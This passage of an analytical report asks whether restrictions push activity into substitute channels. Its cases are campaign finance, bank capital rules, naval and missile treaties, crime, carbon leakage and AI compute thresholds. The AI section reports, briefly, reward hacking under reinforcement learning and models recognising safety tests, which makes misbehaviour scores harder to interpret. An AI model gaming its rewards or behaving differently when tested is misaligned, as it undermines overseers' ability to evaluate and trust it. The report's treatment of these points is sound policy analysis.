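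The election results suggest that the spending cuts were at least partly real. If incumbents had made up the difference in unreported cash, the lower cap should not have led them to lose so many elections. Hidden spending could still have been substantial, especially if challengers had less of it, but the study cannot measure it.

### When courts lift the limits

Removing a limit should show whether it had been holding money back. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the US Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend unlimited sums on independent political advertising. A lower court soon applied the same reasoning to contributions in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, allowing donors to give unlimited amounts to groups that only spend independently of candidates. Together, the two rulings led to super PACs.

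La Raja and Schaffner report that companies used the new freedom less than advocacy groups and unions did, though many people had expected companies to use it most. They also report that business interests never gave independent groups nearly as much as they had once given parties in soft money. One reason was the risk of a public backlash, which Target, the retail chain, faced soon after the ruling. It gave $100,000 to a business group that supported a candidate for governor of Minnesota who favoured lower corporate taxes. The candidate also opposed same-sex marriage, and after calls for a boycott the company apologised to its employees.

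In 2004, corporate soft money donors mostly stayed out of 527 groups. A company that wants good relations with a committee chair gains little from publicly attacking the chair's opponent, and it may lose customers. But companies can give to nonprofits that do not name their donors, so the disclosed total understates what they spend.

Rich individuals behaved differently. The casino owner Sheldon Adelson spent close to $100 million on 34 candidates and groups in the 2012 election, including $20 million on a super PAC that supported Newt Gingrich for president. The court rulings don't explain all of this spending, because individuals had been free to buy their own advertisements since 1976, and Soros had given $24 million to 527 groups six years before *Citizens United*. The rulings made it easier for rich donors to pool their money and hire professionals to spend it.

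Measuring the effect of lifting the limits requires an estimate of how much super PAC donors would otherwise have spent on private advertising and 527 groups. If they would have spent nearly as much, lifting the limits mostly moved existing money. If they would have spent much less, the old limits had been keeping some donors' money out of politics, which would count against the idea that donors always find a way around restrictions.

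### The end of the cap on party coordination

The Supreme Court ended the caps on coordinated party spending in June 2026 with its 6–3 decision in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC*, creating another chance to see whether money moves back to a route when its limits are lifted. Colorado Politics' *GOP poised to flex midterm cash advantage after Supreme Court win* (2026) reports that the caps had been $65,300 for most House candidates and between $130,600 and about $4.1 million for Senate candidates, depending on the state.

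Parties could already spend more than this independently of candidates. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which supports Republican Senate candidates, told supporters that it had produced most of its advertising without being able to discuss the message, audience or timing with the campaigns. After the ruling, it could plan the same advertisements with the candidate.

A sharp rise in coordinated spending would therefore be unsurprising, and it would not show that donors had left super PACs. Readers of spending reports can easily mistake one for the other, as some invented figures show.

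| Case ($ millions) | Party, coordinated | Party, independent | Super PACs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ruling | 10 | 90 | 200 | 300 |
| The party changes how it spends | 90 | 10 | 200 | 300 |
| Donors also move $40m to the party | 130 | 10 | 160 | 300 |
| The party instead raises $40m in new money | 130 | 10 | 200 | 340 |

In the second row, coordinated spending rises ninefold even though no donor changes where they give. Party spending is the same in the last two rows, so only the super PAC column shows whether money returned to the parties from outside groups. Because super PAC spending might have grown anyway, a researcher would also have to check whether donors who gave more to parties gave less to super PACs.

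The largest donors will find it difficult to shift their spending from super PACs to parties, although Greenwood (2026), in *What SCOTUS's Campaign Finance Ruling Means for Parties*, raises the possibility that most political spending could move that way. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits On Coordination Between Political Parties* (2026) notes that the ruling left the limits on gifts to parties in place. A donor can give each of a party's three national committees $44,300 a year in ordinary gifts, or about $266,000 in total over two years. Someone who had planned to give a super PAC $10 million could move less than 3% of it to the party, or none if they had already reached the party limits.

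A smaller donor who had split $50,000 between a party and a super PAC could now give all of it to the party, which has become more useful to its candidates. The ruling may therefore bring some money from moderately rich donors back to the parties, while the biggest donors keep giving to super PACs. President Trump's super PAC alone reported more than $300 million before the ruling.

The ruling could also increase a party's influence even if its budget stays the same. Candidates know their own message and schedule, so joint planning should help avoid duplicated or clumsy advertisements. In Krasno and Sorauf's survey evidence, voters often mistook outside advertisements for a candidate's own, which suggests that the gain in persuasion may be modest. But a donor who wants a senator's gratitude would probably earn more of it with money that the senator can help direct.

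The parties may not benefit equally from the end of limits on coordinated spending. At the end of May 2026, the Republican National Committee had about $125 million in the bank and its Democratic counterpart had $14.8 million, but Republican candidates had mostly raised less than their Democratic opponents. Coordination lets the Republican Party use its larger reserves to make up for its candidates' weaker fundraising. CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down coordinated campaign spending limits* (2026) reports that Democratic campaign committees had urged the Court to keep the limits.

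Advertising prices also complicate the measurement. US law entitles candidates to lower television rates before an election, and the NRSC says these can be 3 to 13 times lower than what it pays. It hopes to get the candidate rates for coordinated advertisements too. Lawyers for the Democrats respond that broadcasters owe those rates only to candidates, and a lower court was still considering the question when the Supreme Court ruled.

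If the Republicans win that dispute, dollars will become a poor measure of party activity. Suppose the party used to spend $30 million on independent advertisements and can now buy advertisements at a third of the price. With $20 million in coordinated spending, it could run twice as many. The reports would show spending down by a third, and a researcher looking for money returning from super PACs might conclude that parties had become less important.

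Cheaper television rates would also give the party a reason to coordinate even if it didn't want to work more closely with its candidates. A researcher could separate these motives by comparing television with online advertising or mail, where candidates have no special rate. If parties move their mail budgets into coordination as quickly as their television budgets, they probably value the joint planning itself. If they move only their television budgets, the discount is the more likely cause.

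## What happened when banks, navies, crime and emissions were restricted

Researchers can follow mortgages more easily than campaign money, because US lenders of every kind report most of their home loans to the government. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators tightened the rules on banks. Most of these rules did not apply to shadow banks, which lend without taking deposits and usually sell their mortgages soon after making them.

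### Home loans

Shadow banks nearly doubled their share of new US mortgages between 2007 and 2015. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, compared places where banks faced more regulatory pressure with places where they faced less. They looked at four kinds of pressure, including capital requirements (the minimum share of a bank's funding that must come from its shareholders) and lawsuits over mortgages. For all four, banks lent less where the pressure was greater, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the market, they attribute about 60% of shadow banks' growth to regulation and about 30% to better technology.

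The 60% is the share of shadow banks' growth that regulation caused, whereas a displacement rate is the share of lost bank lending that shadow banks replaced. Suppose shadow banks' lending grew by $100 billion, and regulation caused $60 billion of that. The displacement rate would be 0.75 if the same regulation cut bank lending by $80 billion, but only 0.3 if it cut bank lending by $200 billion.

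The 60% is also uncertain. Chicago Booth's *What's Driving the Growth in 'Shadow Banking'* reports that a 2017 draft put regulation's share at up to 55% and technology's at 35%. Slides by Buchak and colleagues report that shadow banks' market share rose 6.5 percentage points more in a county whose banks had average exposure to lawsuits than in a county with none. But adjusting for the big banks' share of each county's market reduces that estimate to 2.3 points.

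Britain provides a more direct estimate of displacement. From the 1990s until the financial crisis, its regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank, ranging from 8% to 23% of assets weighted by risk. British branches of foreign banks followed their home countries' rules instead. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) found that when the regulator raised requirements, the banks it covered lent less and the foreign branches lent more, replacing about a third of the lost lending. The regulator mostly based its decisions on how banks were organised and run, not on how fast they were lending, which makes it more likely that the requirements caused the change. The estimate leaves out companies' borrowing from abroad and bond sales, so total displacement may have been higher.

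How much lending moves from banks to shadow banks depends heavily on the type of loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed US companies, buy mortgages up to a certain size. Larger mortgages, known as jumbo loans, are much harder to sell, so lenders usually have to keep them. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking*, found that shadow banks gained 30% of the market for smaller loans between 2008 and 2017, while banks kept around 80% of the jumbo market. Banks' market share jumps by 30 percentage points at the size limit. Borrowers just above and just below the limit should have similar tastes and incomes, so the likely explanation is that shadow banks have no deposits to fund loans they cannot sell.

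Banks can also respond to higher capital requirements by selling loans they would otherwise have kept. In a simulation by Buchak and colleagues, raising the requirement to 9% cuts the lending that banks keep on their books by 88%. Because banks sell many more loans, their total lending falls by only 25%, and mortgage lending by all lenders falls by 10%. If banks had made $60 of every $100 in mortgages beforehand, they would lend $15 less and shadow banks would lend $5 more, a displacement rate of one third.

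Whether this means the rule has failed depends on its purpose. Capital requirements are meant to keep banks from collapsing, and a bank that has sold a mortgage no longer loses money if the borrower defaults. By that standard, the rule can work even if lending barely falls. But the public may still carry some of the risk. The Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, covers lenders' losses on riskier mortgages, and shadow banks make about three-quarters of the loans it insures.

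### Risky loans to companies

In March 2013 three US regulators issued guidance that discouraged banks from making very risky leveraged loans (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt). Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the regulators clarified it in late 2014. Those banks cut back on the loans, and non-banks took over some of the lending. The non-banks also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund these loans.

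*Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) reports that, across the whole market, new leveraged loans still rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2017, to a record $1.03 trillion. Displacement may have been incomplete, because the market might have grown even faster without the guidance.

Two of the three regulators have since concluded that the guidance backfired. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew it on 5 December 2025. The OCC (2025) said the guidance had caused a significant drop in banks' share of the market, "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter." But a fall in market share doesn't measure how much risk returned to the banks through their loans to non-banks.

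That indirect lending has grown. Banks' commitments to business development companies, investment funds that lend to businesses, rose from about $10 billion in 2013 to over $50 billion by 2025 (Volkova 2026, *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*). The Boston Fed puts banks' outstanding loans to all non-bank financial firms at $1.7 trillion in early 2026, up about 40% since late 2024, though part of the increase comes from banks reclassifying older loans.

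Lending through a fund still exposes a bank to less risk than lending directly. Suppose a fund lends $100 to companies, using $60 borrowed from a bank and $40 from its own investors. If the loans lose 30% of their value, the investors lose $30 and the bank loses nothing. If the bank had made the same loans itself, it would have lost the $30.

The shift could therefore make the financial system safer overall. The Boston Fed's *Could the Growth of Private Credit Pose a Risk to Financial System Stability?* notes that private credit funds, which lend investors' money to companies, tend to borrow less than banks, and their investors cannot suddenly withdraw their money. *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, by Begenau and Landvoigt, also finds, in a model, that tighter rules on banks enlarge the shadow banking sector but make the system as a whole safer.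 The main worry is that regulators can see less. The Boston Fed's *Early Warning Signals in Private Credit?* reports that private credit in the United States has passed $1 trillion and most of these funds do not have to publish what they hold.

Some of the lending is now moving back to banks. *Banks pay backhanded compliments to private credit* (Hoffman, 2026) describes large banks refinancing loans that private credit firms had made. Deutsche Bank, for example, was selling $3 billion of debt to replace a year-old loan to the accounting firm Baker Tilly. Hoffman's explanation is that banks charge less and borrowers no longer need the certainty that private lenders offered in a volatile market, though the timing also fits the withdrawal of the guidance. The banks are choosing the safest borrowers, which leaves private lenders with riskier loans than before.

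### Battleships and cruisers

Arms treaties limit things that other countries can count, such as ships and missile launchers, because nobody can count military power directly. The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and stopped most new construction for ten years. The United States kept 18 battleships and battlecruisers (a faster, more lightly armoured type), Britain 22 and Japan 10. The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller ship that protected or attacked trade, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build.

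Navies soon competed to build cruisers. By the end of 1928 Britain and Australia had begun building 15 with 8-inch guns, and Japan had begun 12. The US Congress authorised eight in 1924 and another 15 in 1929. Most of these ships were planned at or just under the treaty limit of 10,000 tons, a clear case of bunching, and some turned out heavier than the limit.

A rough calculation suggests that the cruisers replaced only a small part of what the navies had given up. At the opening of the Washington conference, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the three largest navies scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, in service or under construction, totaling about 1.9 million tons. The resulting treaty kept most of his plan. In 1930 the London Naval Treaty finally limited cruisers with 8-inch guns, to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan. Together these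 came to about 435,000 tons, or 23% of the tonnage Hughes had proposed to scrap.

The true displacement rate could be higher or lower than 0.23. Many of the scrapped ships were old and would have been retired soon anyway, which makes the estimate too low. But Britain needed cruisers to guard its trade routes with or without a treaty, so counting all of them as displacement makes the estimate too high. The calculation also leaves out submarines and smaller cruisers.

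Tonnage also overstates how much fighting power survived. A 16-inch shell weighed roughly eight times as much as an 8-inch one, and a cruiser had far too little armour to face a battleship. The treaty also saved a great deal of money. Apart from two British ships that it permitted, none of the three largest navies began a new battleship until 1937, after the limits had expired.

Aircraft carriers, by contrast, became much more powerful over the following two decades. The treaty capped carrier tonnage too, but it let the United States and Japan turn unfinished battleships or battlecruisers into carriers. The American conversions became the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan's became the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. A navy that moved effort from battleships to carriers in the 1920s may have lost strength at first and gained it later,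 so a comparison made in 1925 would have missed the later gain, which was the most important effect.

### Missiles and warheads

SALT I, the first agreement to limit US and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, froze the number of launchers in May 1972. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. The agreement also capped launchers on submarines, but it left both sides free to put several warheads on each missile and aim them at different targets.

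By 1975 the United States had replaced 550 of its single-warhead Minuteman missiles with a version that carried three. Its 1,054 land-based launchers then held 2,154 warheads. The US Navy also fitted 31 submarines, with 16 launch tubes each, to carry Poseidon missiles, which typically held about ten warheads. The missiles in those 496 tubes could then hit almost 5,000 targets, up from 496. The Soviet Union later deployed 308 very large missiles, known in the West as SS-18s, most of which could carry up to ten warheads.

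A simple product explains why a cap on launchers encourages this:

deliverable warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

Once the number of missiles is fixed, a government that wants more warheads can only put more on each missile. Any limit on a stand-in for power, such as missile numbers or ship tonnage, makes each permitted unit scarcer and so increases the incentive to get as much as possible out of it. Cruiser designers likewise fitted as many guns and as much armour and speed as they could into the permitted 10,000 tons.

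However, SALT I probably caused only part of the growth in warheads. The United States tested missiles with several warheads in 1968 and began deploying them in 1970, partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Both sides would have added many warheads without the agreement. Nobody can observe how many extra warheads the freeze induced, so it is more accurate to say that SALT I left open a route both governments were already taking.

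The additional warheads also made a crisis more dangerous. An attacker who fires two warheads at each silo destroys only one warhead if each missile carries one, but ten if each missile carries ten, which gives both sides a reason to fire first. This resembles Issacharoff and Karlan's worry about outside groups, because the power that remained after the limit took a more harmful form.

SALT I still had some value because it stopped the rapid growth in Soviet land-based launchers. A companion treaty limited missile defences, which reduced each side's need for more warheads to get through them. Negotiators also learned to limit warheads directly. SALT II, signed in 1979, limited the number per missile, though it never formally took effect, and the START treaty of 1991 limited the total.

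### Crime on nearby streets

Criminologists have studied displacement more often than anyone else, mostly by checking whether crime rose near a place that had become harder to rob or burgle. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras, which included 574 checks for crime moving elsewhere. About 26% of the checks found signs of displacement, while 27% found that crime also fell elsewhere, an effect called diffusion of benefits. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison of size, displacement was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime.

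These percentages measure how often researchers found displacement, not how much crime moved. Even if they found it in 26% of checks, the share of crime displaced could be anywhere from very low to very high. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the studies had designs too weak for firm conclusions. The review also excluded projects that relied mainly on targeted policing.

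A separate review of policing aimed at particular places, *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), found that displacement of crime to other places was far from inevitable. A diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls in nearby areas, appeared more likely.

Interviews help explain why offenders often don't move when police crack down on an area. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, studied crackdowns on prostitution and drug dealing in two parts of Jersey City, New Jersey. They found little sign that crime moved to the surrounding streets, where it tended to fall. People who sold sex or drugs said they would lose regular customers if they moved, and dealers also risked a fight with whoever already controlled the new corner.

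A much larger experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, found more displacement. For *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (2021), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to extra police patrols, extra city services such as lighting and rubbish removal, both, or neither. The patrols roughly doubled police time on the selected streets for eight months.

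Crime fell modestly on those streets, though the estimates were imprecise, and property crime in particular seems to have moved nearby. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a fall in total crime of more than about 2–3%. They found weaker evidence that homicides and rapes fell by about 5% across the city, and suggest that patrols may deter crimes of passion more easily than planned crimes. A phone thief can walk to another street, but a man who starts a fight outside a bar usually hasn't planned it and won't look for somewhere else to fight.

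The size of the experiment may also explain why its results differ from those of earlier studies. Suppose patrols prevent two crimes on one street, and both move to the 20 streets around it. Each of those streets then has only 0.1 more crimes on average, an increase that researchers would almost certainly miss in a small study. They would find no displacement, even though the displacement rate was 1. With hundreds of patrolled streets, they have a better chance of detecting the increase. Many of the older studies that found no displacement are therefore weaker evidence than they seem.

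The Bogotá findings do not overturn the other results, however. The Bogotá estimates are imprecise, and patrols may displace more crime in a city where many streets have few police than in one where offenders expect to meet police anywhere.

### Carbon leakage

Climate economists' version of the displacement rate is the leakage rate, which is the increase in emissions outside the regulated area divided by the reduction inside it. They usually give it as a percentage.

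Activity and effect are unusually easy to compare for emissions, because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. Emissions that move elsewhere keep all their effect, unlike a dollar that moves from a party to an outside group. Moving production can also increase the harm. If a steelworks emits 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the foreign plant that replaces it emits 2.2, global emissions rise by 0.7 tonnes for each tonne of steel production that moves.

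Leakage can happen in two main ways. Factories may lose business to foreign competitors or move abroad. The regulated countries may also burn less oil, gas and coal, which lowers world prices and leads other countries to burn more. This second kind can happen even if no company moves or knows that the policy exists.

Economic models usually predict moderate leakage. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012), in *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy*, compared 12 models of a carbon price adopted by rich countries. The models predicted leakage rates of 5% to 19%, with an average of 12%.

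Studies of Europe's emissions trading system, which makes large polluters hold a permit for each tonne they emit, generally find that companies shifted little or none of their emissions elsewhere. Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, found that regulated French manufacturers cut their emissions by 14–16% compared with similar unregulated firms, with no sign that they had outsourced polluting production. In *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that multinationals moved emissions out of Europe between 2007 and 2014.

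The restriction in these studies was fairly mild. Permit prices were low for much of the period, and the EU gave many permits away, especially to industries that faced foreign competition. A much higher carbon price without free permits might drive more production abroad. The studies also cannot detect leakage through world fuel prices, because those prices would affect the comparison firms too.

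Other data do show leakage. Aichele and Felbermayr (2015), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, studied the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for rich countries only. They estimate that committing to a target raised the carbon contained in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%. This figure compares imports with earlier imports, not with the cut in domestic emissions, so it is not a leakage rate. China's exports also boomed in those years for many other reasons, which the researchers tried to adjust for.

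California's carbon market gives the clearest example of companies moving emissions. Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022), in *Real Effects of Climate Policy*, compared plants in California with plants in other US states after the market began in 2013. Companies that were short of money shifted production and emissions to other states where they already owned similar plants with spare capacity, and their total emissions rose. Companies with easier access to money did not shift production this way, but their total emissions did not fall.

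### What predicts a high displacement rate

Five conditions might raise the displacement rate: close substitutes, ease of switching, a few determined actors, a long time to adapt, and weak monitoring of the second channel. Four fields are too few to separate their effects, especially since banks, navies, thieves and steelmakers differ in many other ways. We can learn more by comparing cases within a field, such as jumbo loans and smaller ones.

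| Factor | Banking | Arms control | Crime | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | Supports: loans that are easy to sell moved, jumbo loans mostly did not | Mixed: warheads fit, but navies also built cruisers, a poor substitute | Supports: theft moved more than violence | Supports: firms used similar plants |
| Low moving costs | Supports: shadow banks enter easily | Supports: new missiles used existing silos and submarines | Supports: dealers feared losing customers | Supports: firms used spare capacity |
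| Few determined actors | Against: thousands of lenders and borrowers took part | Supports | Mixed: planned crime moved, but offenders were many | Against: large polluters mostly stayed |
| Long time to adapt | Supports: other lenders filled the gap slowly | Mixed: the new missiles were ready early | Against: theft moved within eight months | Unclear: little leakage over years, but prices were low |
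| Weak monitoring of the second channel | Supports, but cannot be separated from lighter rules | Mixed: everyone could see the cruisers | Untested | Untested |

Close substitutes and low moving costs are the best-supported explanations, though the two are often hard to tell apart. A mortgage that Fannie Mae will buy is nearly the same product whoever makes it, and a shadow bank can enter the market without building up deposits. The same pattern appears when the restriction falls on shadow banks instead. When Buchak and colleagues simulate a rise of one percentage point in the cost of funding loans through Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, shadow banks lend $600 billion less and banks only $106 billion more, a displacement rate of about 0.18. They also expect higher capital requirements to cut lending more in Britain than in the United States, because British banks have no comparably large market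 in which to sell their mortgages.

Cruisers are the main exception. They were a poor substitute for battleships, yet navies built dozens of them. This is consistent with the two-channel example, in which an actor that cannot spend its money elsewhere puts it into an inferior channel and loses influence. Navies could keep some of the money they saved on battleships, and admirals still wanted ships. A poor substitute therefore seems to limit how much power an actor keeps more reliably than it limits how much activity shifts to the substitute.

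Displacement seems to depend more on how determined the actors are than on how few they are. Governments that feared each other found ways to add warheads, and people who steal for a living had more reason to move to another street than people who fight on impulse. But the mortgage market shows that displacement can be large without a few determined actors. Borrowers don't have to care about capital requirements, and a family that accepts a better offer from a shadow bank moves some lending out of the banking system without knowing it.

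Displacement can also be easier to stop when few actors are involved. Five governments could negotiate a limit on cruisers, although only three fully accepted it. Bogotá had too many thieves for any regulator to negotiate with them all.

The evidence on how long replacement takes comes mostly from small business lending. *The Decline of Big-Bank Lending to Small Business* (Chen, Hanson and Stein, 2017) shows that the four largest US banks sharply reduced this lending from 2008, and that total small business credit at first fell in counties where those banks had been most important. *The Rise of Finance Companies and FinTech Lenders in Small Business Lending* (Gopal and Schnabl, 2020) finds that by 2016 finance companies and online lenders had offset almost all of the decline in bank lending. A study ending in 2010 would therefore have found much less replacement than one ending in 2016. The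 banks cut back for several reasons besides regulation, so these results are better evidence of how quickly lenders replace one another than of the effect of a rule.

Regulators can also close gaps over time. Negotiators limited the number of heavy cruisers after eight years, and START limited warheads 19 years after SALT I had left them out. A rule's total effect depends on whether people find a second channel before the authorities close it.

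Weak monitoring is the hardest factor to test because it can mean two things. The authorities may see the second channel but have no rule against using it, as with cruisers, or they may not see it at all. Every case of displacement here involved a channel with lighter rules, but displacement did not require hidden activity. British regulators knew that foreign branches were lending more but could do little about it, because the branches answered to regulators in other countries.

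Hidden channels mainly make displacement harder to measure and respond to. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph a missile silo but not the warheads inside. Later treaties therefore relied on counting rules, which assumed that each missile of a given type carried a set number of warheads, and START added inspections on the ground. The EU has taken a similar step for carbon. Since January 2026, importers of steel, cement and several other goods have had to account for the emissions from making them, and they will have to pay for those emissions. A steelmaker can still move abroad, but it loses much of the saving on steel it sells back to Europe.

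## Whether thresholds push developers toward smaller training runs

In banking, crime and emissions, activity moved most readily where people had a close substitute and could easily switch to it. For a developer who wants to stay below a compute threshold, the obvious substitute is a smaller training run. If a smaller run can produce nearly the same model, many of the models that lawmakers wanted to cover will fall below the threshold. But a move to smaller runs would not by itself show that developers were avoiding the law, because they have plenty of other reasons to use less compute.

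### Training after the main run

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model, increasingly through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, such as correctly answering a mathematics problem. Epoch AI estimates that pretraining took 90–99% of training compute when lawmakers were drafting the EU's AI Act, so most of the operations counted as training at that time would have come from pretraining.

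A little post-training can now add a lot of ability. OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o by adding a little training and letting the model reason for longer before answering. On a set of hard mathematics problems, o1 scored 95% and GPT-4o scored 50%. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as its pretraining. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI would have gained almost nothing by spending o1's extra compute on more pretraining.

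Older kinds of post-training did much less. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that fine-tuning with 14.4% of the original training compute improves a model's general performance by only about 2%. The newer gains are also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers expanded reinforcement learning, but not on a test that allowed models five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools. This may be because developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks of that kind.

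Figures that two leading companies published in late 2026 show how much ability post-training can add. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. He proposed that companies agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, that they would not cross until they could better understand and monitor their models.

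Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and he also published Anthropic's own loss curve. A report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives the figures he compared. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests.

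| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.88, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward reinforcement learning, which could do harm. A badly designed reward can teach a model to maximise the score instead of doing the task. Among Anthropic's recent models, those built on larger pretrained models did better in its automated tests for misbehaviour, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan cautions that models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes these scores harder to interpret.

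Developers could less easily avoid a compute threshold than a limit on loss by shifting to reinforcement learning, because the EU and state laws count that compute too. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, a developer that began with a tenth as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining would use equal amounts within five months, and its total compute would rise by about 80%.

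### Learning from a larger model

Counting only the compute used to train a distilled model leaves out the compute used to train the larger "teacher" model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and only 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta later used distillation for its smaller Llama 4 models. Epoch AI estimates that their teacher, Behemoth, had used 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP while it was still in training.

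Developers can also have one model write training text for another. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote such synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pretraining. Epoch AI calls phi-4 an extreme case. The EU counts some of the compute used to produce synthetic data, whereas President Biden's order did not. Reinforcement learning often uses a reward model to grade the main model's answers, and Epoch AI notes that compute rules tend to leave out the compute used to build it.

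Pistillo and Villalobos add two methods that build on an existing model. Reusing what an earlier model has learned can cut the compute needed for a new one by a factor of up to about ten. Expansion, which enlarges a trained model and then continues its training, saves between 20% and 76%. For a model that would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch, a 20% saving leaves 2.4 × 10^25, still well above the EU's threshold, while a 76% saving leaves 7.2 × 10^24, which is below it. Whether the model then avoids the threshold depends on whether the law also counts the compute used to train the original.

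These savings all require a strong existing model. Distillation needs a teacher model, synthetic data needs a capable model to generate it, and reasoning training works well only on a strong pretrained model, according to Epoch AI. Someone still has to do the large training run, even if its compute isn't counted toward the smaller model. A developer that trains both models may already have regulatory duties because of the larger one, so distillation may relieve it of fewer duties than the smaller model's compute count suggests.

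A separate company can benefit more from distillation. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to distil from it. MiniMax's training count would not include the compute Anthropic used to build Claude. A threshold can therefore cover the large model in which an ability first appears but miss later models that copy that ability.

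A cap that bound every developer would reduce these savings but not eliminate them. Nobody could train a teacher model above the cap. However, Pistillo and Villalobos explain that a developer could reuse a model from below the threshold and end up with one that matches or exceeds it, and the same would be true under a cap.

### More computation for each answer

Hooker also pointed out that a count of training computation misses what a model gains after training, when its developer lets it work longer on each question, try several answers or use tools such as web search. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and the emerging British rules do not address the computation used to run a model after training.

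Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of computation per answer can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to 1 million times the efficient amount can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

Using a smaller training run and more compute per answer is expensive for a popular product. Suppose a large training run costs $250 million, a run with a hundredth of the compute costs $2.5 million, and an ordinary answer costs one cent. The developer saves $247.5 million on training but pays between $1 and $10 per answer. The extra spending cancels the saving after about 250 million answers at $1 each, or 25 million at $10 each. A widely used chatbot could reach either figure within days.

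Using extra computation on each answer suits someone with a few questions that are each worth a lot. A pharmaceutical company might pay $10 for a better answer, and so might someone designing a weapon. Extra computation may therefore be a poor commercial substitute for a large training run but still preserve much of the danger that a threshold is meant to address.

### Better methods for everyone

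General improvements in training methods reduce the computation needed to train a model of a given capability, without a teacher model or extra computation per answer. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates that training efficiency grows by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, developers would need between about 17 months and nearly four years to do with 10^25 FLOP what once took 10^26.

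In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 they have cut the time on standard hardware from about 45 minutes to under two, through 82 improvements. Some of these changes may make the chips work faster without reducing the number of operations, so that number could have fallen by less than the training time. Techniques that help a tiny model also may not help a large one as much.

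OpenAI's loss figures provide the clearest recent signal at the frontier. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving major mathematics problems. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models give to the correct next token rose from about 40% to 47%.

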